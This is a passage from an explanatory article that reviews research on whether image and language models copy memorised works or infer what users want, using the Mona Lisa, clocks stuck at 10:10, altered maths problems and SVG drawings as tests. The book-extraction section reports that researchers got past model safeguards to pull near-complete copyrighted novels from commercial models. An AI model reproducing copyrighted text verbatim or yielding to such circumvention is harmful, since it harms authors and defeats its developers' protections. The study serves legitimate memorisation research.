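| "My cat, Mona Lisa, asleep on a chair" | A cat with traces of the painting, such as a dark dress or a winding road | An ordinary cat |
| "The Mona Lisa, for my four-year-old to colour in" | The painting, or whatever usually goes with words about colouring | Thick outlines, no shading and few small areas |

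Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the frown, the cat or the colouring page, so those tests remain proposals. The evidence is better for descriptions that omit names and for requests to alter familiar sights other than paintings.

### Famous titles

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic studied what image models do with the titles of well-known works. They took 767 titles from Wikidata, a public database, keeping only works with Wikipedia articles in more than 20 languages. The titles belonged to 374 still images, such as paintings and album covers, and 393 films and television series. Five diffusion models each made ten pictures from every title, with no artist's name or other clue.

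The study scores recognition separately from copying. Cultural Reference Alignment (CRA) is the share of the ten pictures that a standard image-comparison program rates as close to the work. For Visual Reuse (VR), the researchers cut each recognised picture into 16 rectangles and counted the share that closely matched some part of the original. They then combined the two in a score called Cultural Reference Transformation:

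$$\text{CRT} = \text{CRA} \times (1 - \text{VR})$$

Google's Imagen 4 had a CRA of 0.623 and a VR of 0.281 on still images, so its CRT was 0.623 × (1 − 0.281) = 0.448. The table's last two columns come from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers changed the wording of the prompts.

| Model (still images) | CRA | VR | CRT | Works still recognised after a synonym | Works still recognised from a description |
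|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 0.623 | 0.281 | 0.448 | 31% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.572 | 0.254 | 0.426 | 24% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.535 | 0.165 | 0.447 | 12% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.489 | 0.263 | 0.361 | 27% | 22% |
| Flux Schnell | 0.401 | 0.108 | 0.358 | 12% | 27% |

Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3 have almost the same CRT for different reasons. Imagen 4 produces a recognisable version of more works, while Stable Diffusion 3 copies less of the works it renders recognisably. Both parts of CRT, recognition and reuse, agree fairly well with people's judgements. In a check on 1,000 pairs of pictures, the recognition score matched the majority verdict 91 per cent of the time, and reuse correlated with people's ratings at 0.71.

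CRT is useful for studying how models transform famous works, but it would be a bad measure of whether users got what they wanted. A model that returned a perfect Mona Lisa every time would have a CRA of 1, a VR of 1 and a CRT of 0. Imagen 4 came close to this with *Pillars of Creation*, a famous space photograph. All ten of its pictures were recognisable, and its CRT was 0.00.

In the follow-up, a language model replaced one word of each title with a synonym, so that *The Scream* became "The Shriek". Another model described each work plainly without naming it, such as a figure on a bridge clutching its face under a red and orange sky. Every model failed to recognise at least 64 per cent of the still works it had recognised from their titles. Descriptions generally reduced recognition less than synonyms did, except with Stable Diffusion 2 on still images. When a model still produced a recognisable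 version, it usually copied less of the original.

This fits learned association well, because a small change in wording often broke the link even though the meaning was nearly the same. It is weaker evidence against intent inference. Someone who wants Munch's painting would normally type its real title, so a user who types "The Shriek" may well want something else.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic looked more closely at one model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to find out which titles work best, using a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures as a stand-in for its training data. For still images, recognition correlated at 0.50 with how distinctive the title was compared with other captions, but at only 0.16 with the number of related pictures in the collection after near-duplicates were removed. *The Kiss* and *Wish You Were Here* are common in the captions, but the model almost never produced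 the famous images, as one would expect from a learned association, since people write "the kiss" under all sorts of pictures. Recognition correlated more strongly with year of creation, at −0.63, with older works doing better. These are correlations from a single model, and the researchers don't claim to have found the causes.

They left out titles containing names, giving "Mona Lisa" as an example, because earlier work suggests that distinctive names make it easier for a model to retrieve a memorised picture. The averages in the table therefore probably understate how reliably the name "Mona Lisa" produces the painting. Most of the titles they tested also describe some of what to draw. A model given *Lady with an Ermine*, another Leonardo, could partly match the painting by drawing a lady with an ermine, but nothing in the words "Mona Lisa" suggests folded hands or a winding road.

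Even a distinctive name doesn't always produce the famous picture. In one of the paper's examples, Stable Diffusion XL drew a generic portrait for Van Gogh's *Portrait of Père Tanguy*, evidently one of a few names that the name-removal software missed. An easy extra test for the Mona Lisa would be to use its Italian name, "La Gioconda", which refers to the same painting but is much rarer in English captions.

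In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, van Noord and Garcia (2025) asked whether iconic images have an outsized influence on what models generate, as they do on the pictures people make. They traced outputs to training data, measured similarity, and ran a user study. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic report that van Noord and Garcia found no evidence of such an effect. This is compatible with the findings above if a famous picture dominates the output for its own title but has little effect on anything else. The Mona Lisa could then be almost unavoidable when a user names it but have little effect when the user asks for a portrait of their aunt.

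### Getting the picture without asking for it

Some famous images appear even when the prompt doesn't name them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* with 50 characters from films, cartoons and video games, mainly using Playground v2.5, an open image model. About 60 per cent of the characters appeared when the prompt named them, and about 48 per cent appeared when it gave a description of about 60 words instead of the name. The words "videogame, plumber" alone consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

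The most telling part of the study is how the researchers chose their keywords. They compared several methods, including asking a language model for the best words and measuring how similar each word was to the character's name inside the image model. The most effective method was to count which words most often appeared alongside the name in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned pictures. Twenty keywords chosen this way produced more characters than the full descriptions did. This is about as direct as evidence for learned association gets from outside a model, because the captions predicted which words would bring up the picture. (GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, judged whether a character had appeared, and it was right about 82.5 per cent of the time.)

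It's harder to say whether users got what they wanted. Many people who type "videogame, plumber" may well have Mario in mind, so a system that inferred their intent might draw him too. He et al. judge whether an image matches the user's intention by checking for general traits, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, so any cartoon mouse would count as a success. A cleaner test would ask for a video-game plumber who looks nothing like Mario.

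Somepalli and colleagues started with a prompt that named Hokusai and his *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, then removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still generated waves with a structure like Hokusai's, although a user who typed only those two words would have given no sign of wanting his wave in particular.

They also found that adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a random prompt produced one particular sofa about 20 per cent of the time. Presumably sellers had repeatedly photographed their prints above the same sofa. A guess about the user's wishes would be a very odd explanation for the sofa, since the phrase asks for a print to hang on a wall.

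Sag uses the term "Snoopy problem" for how easily image models reproduce cartoon characters. A model trained on a thousand different drawings labelled "Snoopy" learns what they share, which is enough to draw the character. Stable Diffusion produces pictures of Barack Obama in the same way. Sag found that the problem extends beyond characters. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, produced pictures strikingly like Banksy's stencil of a girl with a red balloon when the prompt described the scene without naming Banksy.

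Like Snoopy, the Mona Lisa appears online in many variations, including ones with moustaches, sunglasses and cats, as well as in near-identical copies. A model can learn from the variations that the woman stays recognisable when details change, so it may alter the Mona Lisa more easily than an equally famous painting that nobody parodies.

### Horses riding astronauts

Researchers have been testing altered requests with everyday objects for longer. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman asked people whether DALL·E 2's pictures showed the simple relations in their prompts, such as one object being on or in another. The participants judged that only about 22 per cent did.

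The best-known example from that year is an astronaut riding a horse, which DALL·E 2 was famous for drawing. The image models of the time failed when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. The reversal is a good test because both requests use the same words, so a system that responds only to which words are present will draw the more common arrangement both times.

In 2025, Marcus tried the reversed request on Imagen 4 and got no correct pictures in four attempts. He also asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right wrist showing twenty past three. Imagen 4 put the watch on the wrong arm and got the time wrong. Its picture of a stack of coloured blocks, which the first Imagen had got wrong three years earlier, was nearly correct, and its lettering was much better.

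Marcus then asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey, acknowledged the mistake when he pointed it out, and still couldn't correct the picture. The acknowledgement may have been just role-play, but if the chat model did understand the request, the failure was in generating the picture.

Scott Alexander took the opposite side of this dispute. In 2022 he bet a reader that image models would soon combine the parts of a scene correctly. The bet had five prompts, including one for a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could get three of the five scenes completely right at least once in ten tries. In July 2025 he announced that ChatGPT had met the terms. Marcus denied that this settled the larger question.

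Alexander won his bet, and people who expected these models to stay at their 2022 level were wrong. But one success in ten tries is a low standard for claiming that a model understands requests. In his own tests that year, Marcus distinguished between whether someone can coax a model into making a particular picture and whether the model will interpret any given prompt correctly. The bet covered only the first, but the second matters much more to a user who types one request and takes what comes back.

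### Clocks that will not leave ten past ten

Clocks allow a more exact test, because anyone can compare the hands with the requested time. Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10, and image models tend to reproduce that time. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked for various times, 10:10 was the most frequent result for several models. It made up 48 per cent of the readable clocks from Flux.2 and 47 per cent of those from Gemini's Nano Banana.

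For *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) used image models to generate pictures of three identical clocks, all on 7 October 2026. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed ten past ten in 67 per cent of the pictures from 52 models. He then asked 20 current models to set the clocks to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One version of the prompt gave the times in digits, another described where each hand should point, and a third added a drawn diagram of the dials.

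| What the prompt gave | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | not applicable | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a diagram | 75% | 2% |

Written instructions weakened the habit considerably, but about two-thirds of the pictures still had at least one wrong clock. Careful wording did no better than plain digits. The diagram helped a great deal, which means many of these models can draw the hands in the right place but have trouble converting words into angles. In an earlier pilot, six pictures had the requested time printed on the dial while the hands stayed at ten past ten.

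The study has some weaknesses. AI models read almost all of the clocks, although two models agreed on about 96 per cent of them. The diagram also made some clocks plainer, which may have made them easier to draw. The habit probably comes from advertisements in the training data, but Cazzaniga did not test this.

Results vary enormously between models, which the averages don't show. These results come from a repeat of the experiment on a second platform, with 18 pictures for each kind of prompt.

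| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time requested (of 54) | Correct pictures from digits (of 18) | Correct pictures with a diagram (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 | 18 | 18 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 42 | 9 | 13 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| Flux.3 | 53 | 0 | 8 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

With text alone, the two GPT 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, correctly drew all 162 clocks in the 54 pictures they made from digits across both platforms. The claim that image models cannot draw clocks correctly is therefore out of date, at least for the best models. Nano Banana 2, which probably made the Gemini picture of the Mona Lisa, got 15 out of 27 right.

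Seedream 5 Pro strongly tends to draw clocks at ten past ten, but stops completely when someone asks for another time. A strong association therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a model from following a request that conflicts with it. Ideogram 4.5 hardly ever draws ten past ten and still gets the requested times wrong, so its failures must have some other cause. Likewise, if a system is asked for a frowning Mona Lisa and doesn't draw a frown, that alone doesn't show that the association with her famous smile caused the failure.

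Cazzaniga mentions the full wine glass as another request that departs from a familiar default. Image models have often drawn glasses part-full, as photographers usually show them, even when users wanted wine up to the brim. He did not test this case, and a model that draws clocks correctly may still fail with wine glasses.

### Better inference or more training data

It isn't clear why the GPT 2.5 models do so well. A language model may work out where the hands belong before the generator starts. OpenAI may have trained the generator on many pictures of clocks with accurate captions, since wrong clocks had become a well-known embarrassment. Or the generator may have improved at following descriptions in general. Cazzaniga used the models through other companies' platforms and could not see what happened to his prompts before they reached the models.

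In 2025 Marcus asked for a tree on a monkey because he was worried that a company could have trained its models on horses riding astronauts, an example that had been notorious for three years. One of OpenAI's models did better on some of his old examples but failed on the new one of the left-handed woman. Added training data would produce that pattern, but the new request was also harder, because the model had to get two hands, a time and some tiny lettering right. Marcus also gives only a few examples.

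A large set of unfamiliar requests is more informative, since a company is less likely to have trained on them one by one. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) built 1,092 scenarios from school-level science and social studies for *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* Each scenario had three prompts: one followed the normal rules of the world, one changed a rule and described the result, and one changed the rule but left the model to work out the result. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects the farmer to bring food every morning until the day he kills it.

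All 14 models did worse when the prompt changed the rules of a scene. According to one of the two AI judges, the four commercial models scored between 0.91 and 0.95 on normal scenes and between 0.63 and 0.67 on altered ones. The ten open models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 on altered scenes. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because a model got zero for an altered scene if its normal version of the same scene scored below half. These zeros are unlikely to explain most of the drop for the commercial models, because they did so well on normal scenes.

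Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of key objects and properties with descriptions, on the theory that a name evokes its usual picture. All ten open models improved, by between 0.01 and 0.09. Names therefore account for some of the failure on these prompts, as the association view predicts, but only a small part. As with Ideogram's clocks, learned associations can't be the whole explanation, because in a simpler test with abstract symbols, several models were already poor at following ordinary rules, and changing the rules made little difference. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 either way.

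The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from BAGEL, an open model with a variant that reasons before it draws. The variant scored 0.44 on described changes, compared with 0.29 for the standard model, and 0.30 compared with 0.16 when it had to work out the result. It also did better on normal scenes, so some of the gain may be a general improvement. But it gained more on altered scenes, which suggests that working through a request first helps a model depart from the usual picture.

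The progress since 2022 looks too broad to come only from fixing famous failures, since the commercial models also do fairly well on new scenarios. But their abilities are uneven. Nano Banana Pro was the best model in Lei and colleagues' study and one of the worst with clocks. A general ability to work out what people want should carry over from one task to the other, unless the generator couldn't draw the result. This unevenness is closer to the patchy maps of the taxi models trained on shortest routes.

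All of these tests are also limited in what they can show about intent. Someone who asks for a clock showing ten to seven has said exactly what they want. A correct clock shows that the words of the request outweighed the familiar picture. This is necessary for serving an unusual wish, but it involves very little guessing about the person. Even the hardest prompts in Lei and colleagues' study require a model to infer what follows from a rule, not what the user's purpose is.

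### Testing the frown, the cat and the colouring page

Tests on the Mona Lisa itself would need comparison pictures. A researcher could request 50 frowning Mona Lisas and 50 frowning portraits of an invented Renaissance woman, then have people judge the mouths without seeing the rest of each picture. Suppose 48 of the invented women frown but only 30 of the Mona Lisas do. The model can draw a frown, so the gap of 18 pictures would be a fair estimate of how much the famous smile interferes. If only 30 of each frowned, the model would be bad at frowns in general.

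A high score for the Mona Lisa would be harder to interpret, because the model may have learned from parodies what she looks like when she frowns. Stranger changes, such as raising her left hand to shade her eyes, would help because there are probably few pictures of them.

A request for a picture of a cat named Mona Lisa tests whether a model can set aside the painting when the context gives the name another meaning. The same request for a cat called Biscuit would serve as a comparison. If Mona Lisa the cat keeps appearing in front of a hazy landscape and Biscuit doesn't, the painting is influencing the images. An occasional picture frame on the wall would be weaker evidence, since an owner who chose that name might enjoy the joke. To rule this out, the user could say that the cat came from a shelter with the name and that nobody in the family likes the painting. This adds the word "painting"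 to the prompt while making it even clearer that the user wants an ordinary cat.

The colouring page comes closest to testing intent inference, because its most important requirements are unstated. A four-year-old needs thick lines and large areas, and the misty landscape should probably go. But a model could have learned to associate these features with the phrase "colouring page", since published colouring pages already have thick lines and there must be plenty of Mona Lisas among them. A better request would avoid the phrase and say that the picture is for a child who has four fat crayons and gives up when the gaps are too small. The request could then be repeated for a patient adult with fine pencils. Both people want the Mona Lisa in outline, so if the system adjusts for who will be colouring it, the child's version should have fewer and larger spaces.

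## Recited text, altered problems and a Mona Lisa drawn in code

When an image service fails to draw a frowning Mona Lisa, outsiders often can't tell whether the chat model misread the request or the image generator couldn't draw the frown. Written output mostly avoids this problem, because the same language model reads the request and writes the answer. Copying is also easier to detect in writing, since anyone can compare two texts word by word.

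### Reciting a book

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much of some well-known books four commercial models could reproduce. They gave a model a sentence or two from the beginning of a book and measured how much of the rest it wrote. They counted only long, unbroken passages that matched nearly word for word, so phrases that two texts might share by chance did not raise the score. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

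| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers used different settings for each model, and they don't claim that the results rank the models by overall risk. The figure for GPT-4.1 is particularly hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Its parameters may hold much more of the book than it reproduced.

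*Harry Potter* was also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven in-copyright books, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the text or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94 per cent of each of four books, two in copyright and two in the public domain.

Chance cannot explain results like these. The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Tests of this kind usually prompt a model with 50 tokens and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. If a model gave each correct token of an unfamiliar novel a probability of one half, which would be remarkably good, its chance of success would be $0.5^{50}$, less than one in a quadrillion. To have an even chance of getting 1,000 tokens right, it would need a typical probability of about 0.9993 per token. A novelist could have continued most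 sentences in many ways, so a model can only give such high probabilities to the actual words if training has stored them in some form.

Authors Alliance quotes a second study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, that supports the same conclusion. After further training only on books by Haruki Murakami, models could reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80 per cent of a book. Single passages ran to more than 460 words. Murakami's books do not contain this text, so the models must have stored it already, and the further training made it easier to extract. The pruned image models likewise still held pictures that their captions no longer produced.

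But these amounts are a poor guide to ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They also deliberately tried to get copies, so they measured what Cooper and Grimmelmann call extraction. Someone who wants help with a job application doesn't prompt the model with the first line of a novel, and many different letters would suit them. Ahmed and colleagues didn't estimate how often such a person receives copied text.

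The models are also old now. The researchers ran their experiments in August and September 2025, and by the end of November Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat service. But their procedure still worked on some of the systems in December, so the problem wasn't limited to one retired model.

Authors Alliance argues that a recited passage does not compete with the book it came from, and compares such passages to the short extracts in Google Books. This is convincing for a paragraph or a page, but much less so for 95.8 per cent of a novel. Still, few people would go to the trouble of extracting *Harry Potter* from a model in order to read it.

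Recitation doesn't help to decide between learned association and intent inference, because a person who asks for the rest of a book wants the stored text, and either process would produce it. The plain request for the Mona Lisa has the same problem. Telling the two explanations apart requires a user who wants something other than what the model has stored.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

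One way to do this is to change a familiar task so that the remembered answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), with tasks such as addition in unfamiliar number bases.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. (Converted to base ten, the two base-nine numbers are 25 and 56, which add up to 81, or nine nines.) A model that answers 89 when told to use base nine has followed the usual base-ten pattern, and 89 isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

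The models of the time could do some of the altered tasks, but they did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. This suggests that their success on the ordinary versions depended partly on familiarity, but it doesn't show that they had stored the answers. A model could also get 89 by using a learned rule to carry when a column reaches ten, because 7 + 2 is only nine and the rule would carry nothing. A wrong answer in base nine can therefore come from a remembered sum or a remembered method, and people who have only used base ten make the second kind of mistake too.

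*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, made smaller changes. It turned school maths problems from a popular test into templates and filled in new names and numbers. A model that had learned the method should do about equally well on every version, but scores tended to fall when the numbers changed. Scores fell further when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

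Here is an invented problem of that last kind. A painter buys 12 brushes on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, and three of Tuesday's brushes are slightly shorter than the rest. How many brushes did she buy? The answer is 20, but a model might subtract the three short ones and answer 17. Learned association easily explains this mistake, since school problems rarely include numbers that aren't needed.

But a listener trying to work out what the speaker wants, as in the Rational Speech Acts model, might make the same mistake. Someone who mentions three short brushes presumably thinks they matter, and may not count them as proper brushes. So although this kind of problem is a good test of whether a model can ignore a distraction, it is a poor test of whether the model infers intent. The base-nine sum is a better test of that, because the instruction makes clear what the user wants.

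These studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their scores should not be taken as limits on current ones. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help with tasks like carrying digits in base nine. Doing so seems to have helped the image model BAGEL with altered scenes. Image generators have also improved on specific old failures. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT correctly drew a violin without a bridge in July 2025, after including the bridge in all three attempts the previous November.

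Like the horse riding an astronaut, these problems have been public for years and may be in the training data, so a perfect score on them would be weaker evidence now than when they were new. Testing a current model requires newly altered problems.

### Where a method comes from

Another approach is to identify which training documents an answer depended on, as Ruis and colleagues did for factual questions and reasoning problems. The most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer, while those for reasoning problems seldom did and tended to show a procedure for solving that kind of problem.

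Finding the slope of a line is a simple example. The slope between the points (2, 3) and (6, 11) is the change in height divided by the horizontal change, or (11 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 2. The same formula works for any pair of points, so a model that has learned it can answer a question about two points that no document mentions. A single page explaining the formula will have contributed to thousands of different answers.

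"Recitation" is therefore a bad description of what models do with problems like these. But the evidence doesn't establish that they infer intent, because models also learn procedures from their training data and may apply them where they don't belong. Tracing influence in a large language model also depends on estimates.

The finding suggests looking at a drawing of the Mona Lisa for signs of whether the model reproduced a stored picture or used what it had learned about what is in the painting and how to draw such things. An image generator leaves few visible signs of this, while a model that has to draw by writing code leaves more.

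### A portrait made of numbers

SVG, which stands for Scalable Vector Graphics, is a text format for pictures. An SVG file contains a list of shapes with their positions and colours, and a web browser reads the list and draws them. These two lines would draw a very crude face with a mouth:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="40" r="20" fill="tan" />
<path d="M 40 50 Q 50 56 60 50" stroke="brown" fill="none" />
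```

The first line draws a tan circle with a radius of 20, centred 50 units from the left edge and 40 from the top. The second draws a brown curve from the point (40, 50) to the point (60, 50), and the point (50, 56) pulls the curve towards it. Mathematicians call this a quadratic Bézier curve. If the three points are $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ in the order they appear in the code, then every point on the curve is

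$$B(t) = (1-t)^2 P_0 + 2t(1-t)\,P_1 + t^2 P_2$$

for some $t$ between 0 and 1. Halfway along, where $t = 1/2$, the vertical position is 50/4 + 56/2 + 50/4 = 53. SVG measures downwards from the top, so the middle of the mouth is 3 units lower than its corners, and the face has a faint smile. If we change 56 to 44, the middle moves to 47 and the face frowns. An altered request that gives some image generators trouble could come down to one number here, although a model would have to work out which one.

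A language model that writes a recognisable Mona Lisa as a few dozen SVG shapes has to supply facts about the picture, such as that the hands go below the face and that the hair is darker than the skin, and turn them into coordinates. It isn't copying pixels, because the shapes contain none of the 540,000 pixels in a digital photograph of the painting that is 600 pixels wide and 900 high.

Even if the drawing looks right, the model could still be copying code. People publish SVG files on the web, and some of them probably show the Mona Lisa, since the painting is so widely reproduced. A model might have memorised one of these files, or learned from several of them roughly where the face and hands should go.

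### From hills with an eye to a whole painting

In January 2023, Mandis asked ChatGPT to draw animals and the Mona Lisa in code, and he described the results in *Drawing pictures of animals with ChatGPT*. The dog was a set of three humps, and the elephant had similar humps with an eye shape floating near the bottom. The monkey looked so much like the elephant that he checked whether he had typed the wrong prompt. The Mona Lisa was no better, though he noted that it was more symmetrical than the walrus.

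The browser could draw ChatGPT's code. The model had learned what SVG looks like as text, but apparently little about how the shapes would look on the page. The humps seem to have been a pattern it used for most animals. If it had memorised a good SVG of the Mona Lisa, this prompt did not get the model to reproduce it.

Mandis also asked for the words "Hello World". ChatGPT used SVG's built-in command for printing text, which he called probably the most correct answer but not what he wanted. When he asked again and ruled out that command, the model wrote curves that didn't form the words and confidently explained which curve made which word. The explanation was like one that would accompany working code, but it wasn't evidence that the model had checked the drawing.

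More than two years later, van Gilst published a gallery of famous paintings that language models had drawn in SVG. He gave more than 15 models, released between 2022 and 2025, no reference images and no examples, so according to van Gilst they had "nothing but their memory of what each artwork looks like". The Mona Lisa is one of the paintings in the gallery, but his written comparison follows Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Van Gilst (2025), in *Can LLMs Recreate Van Gogh's Starry Night Using Only SVG?*, described the results from five OpenAI models:

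| Model | What appeared in the drawing |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Something like a surprised emoji, with yellow dots |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Hills and stars |
| GPT-4o (2024) | A moon, a black streak for the cypress and two white swirls |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | The town, a recognisable cypress and swirling streaks |
| GPT-5 (2025) | All the main elements, with an attempt at the style |

The early result is much like Mandis's, and later drawings are much better. If a later model had memorised somebody's SVG of the painting, the whole composition would probably have appeared at once. Instead, the parts appeared a few at a time, which fits a growing ability to recall what is in the painting and place it on the page. This evidence is weak because it rests on one person's description of a few drawings, and a model could also piece a picture together from partly memorised files.

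Van Gilst writes that the models "weren't trained to draw" and learned from text and code. This is doubtful for the newer ones. In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser describes the models he tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as multimodal, meaning they can handle pictures as well as text. Van Gilst's gallery includes drawings by both. Such models may have learned the layout of the Mona Lisa from pictures as well as written descriptions. They would still have had to convert that layout into shapes, which is different from outputting a stored picture.

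### A pelican nobody had drawn

In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, the programmer Simon Willison asked 16 models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, partly because he was "pretty sure" that no such files existed for a model to have seen. The drawing he describes from a 2024 version of Claude had two circles joined by a triangle for the bicycle, and a grey oval with a beak like a banana for the bird.

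The pelican is a better test of copying than the Mona Lisa because a model has to combine what it has learned about pelicans and bicycles, then work out where the feet go. The advantage of the Mona Lisa is that everyone agrees on what the result should look like. Asking for an SVG of the Mona Lisa riding a bicycle would combine both advantages, since her face should remain recognisable while her pose has to change.

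Models have become much better at drawing pelicans. In November 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had drawn a "lovely" one with a sailor hat, a basket and some fish, and added that Gemini's pelicans had been great for a while. But the pelican test was famous by then, and when another recent model recognised it in its written reasoning, Willison also asked that model for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

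Altered maths problems lose their value in the same way once they are well known. Tom Gally tried to avoid this with a larger set of 30 unusual prompts, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, which he gave to nine leading models in November 2025. Their drawings of a butterfly inspecting a steam engine varied widely. According to Willison (2025), in *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark*, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview drew the best engine, with a butterfly hovering near the chimney, while DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew a floating brown pill and a butterfly that might have been on fire.

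Developers can also teach a model the general skill of drawing with code. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes work on training a model to paint by writing JavaScript, inspired by an artist whose own model had produced close-up flowers and then full compositions. A model trained this way might draw an unfamiliar subject very well, and that would not be recitation. But its success would be evidence of its training in drawing, and much weaker evidence that it had worked out what the user wanted.

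### Drawing with the painting in view

TryAI's drawing experiment, which IBM reported, appears to continue this work with stronger models and better tools. Whether it is evidence about memory depends on what input the models had.

According to TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026), the models "could see the target the whole time". One tool showed them the painting again each time they used it, and another showed them the drawing so far. The experiment therefore tested copying by eye. The models' memory of the painting may have helped, but the design gives no way to measure how much. The second target, *The Starry Night*, doesn't solve this problem because it is nearly as famous. An unknown portrait would have made a better comparison.

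The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each could choose a colour, tip width and pressure, then draw strokes, lines, outlines and dots. They could also smudge an area, rub it out or clear the page. They could not fill a shape with solid colour, so they had to build up tone in layers, as with a real pencil. TryAI scored the drawings of the two paintings by structural similarity, a standard measure that compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures.

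All eight scored drawings finished below their best score. IBM reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash looked at its Mona Lisa 22 times and did best at around the fifth look, after which it made the picture worse. Claude Fable 5 looked 27 times, but its score was nearly flat after the fifth, so its later looks added little. IBM's headline, that the models "kept making it worse", fits Gemini better than Claude. Claude's seven drawings cost about $160, roughly 20 times as much as any other model's.

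A drawing can also finish below its best score by chance. If its score stops improving early on and then varies at random, and the model looks at it 22 times, the score has only a 1 in 22 chance of being highest at the last look. Eight such drawings would all finish below their best with a probability of $(21/22)^8$, or about 69 per cent, even if the extra work did no harm on average. Gemini's long decline is therefore better evidence of a real problem than the fact that all eight drawings finished below their best.

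The tools may have contributed. TryAI's list has no undo command, and erasing an area leaves it white, so a model had no easy way to restore an earlier, better version of its drawing. The score could also fall when a person would see an improvement, for example if a model added an eyebrow in slightly the wrong place.

Revision doesn't always make drawings worse. Glaser let several models look at their own SVG pelicans and improve them until they chose to stop, after four rounds for some and six for others. He concluded that "none knew when to quit". But in the example that Willison (2025) thought most interesting, Claude Opus 4.1 had added pedals, more spokes, a slightly clearer beak, a water bottle and a basket of fish by the fourth round. There was no target picture to score these changes against, and the person who asked for the pelican might have liked even the unrequested additions.

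The pencil drawings show that a bad result need not come from misunderstanding the request. Each model was given the painting and explicitly told to reproduce it, so it had very little to infer about what the user wanted. Grok 4.5 still produced drawings that TryAI called "basically garbage". Across all seven tasks, it spent 65 per cent of its 1,349 tool calls adjusting its settings. IBM reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at the lowest cost. The two models presumably differed in how well they could see, plan and draw.

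Five other tasks, including one to draw a tabby cat asleep on a sunny windowsill, relied more on what the models had learned in training. But they had no reference picture, so TryAI did not score them for similarity.

TryAI has published the program it used, which accepts either a target picture or a written prompt. Anyone could run the missing test by typing "the Mona Lisa" without giving the model a picture. They could then score the result against the painting and compare it with a drawing made while the model could see the painting. This would give a rough measure of how much of the Mona Lisa a model can draw from memory. The same program could then be used to test a prompt for the Mona Lisa with a frown.

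## How image services fill in what a request leaves out

TryAI's request for a tabby cat asleep on a sunny windowsill doesn't specify which way the cat faces, what is outside the window, whether there are curtains, or whether the picture should look like a photograph. Something other than the user's words must determine these details, because a finished picture can't leave them open. The Mona Lisa is unusual because its name alone is enough to determine almost every detail.

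Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, give the example of "A breakfast plate", which people from different cultures will imagine differently. They distinguish this kind of request, which has one meaning but fits an enormous number of pictures, from an ambiguous request, which has several meanings. An image service can leave the missing details to the generator's learned associations, have a language model write them into the prompt, or ask the user.

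### Leaving it to the generator

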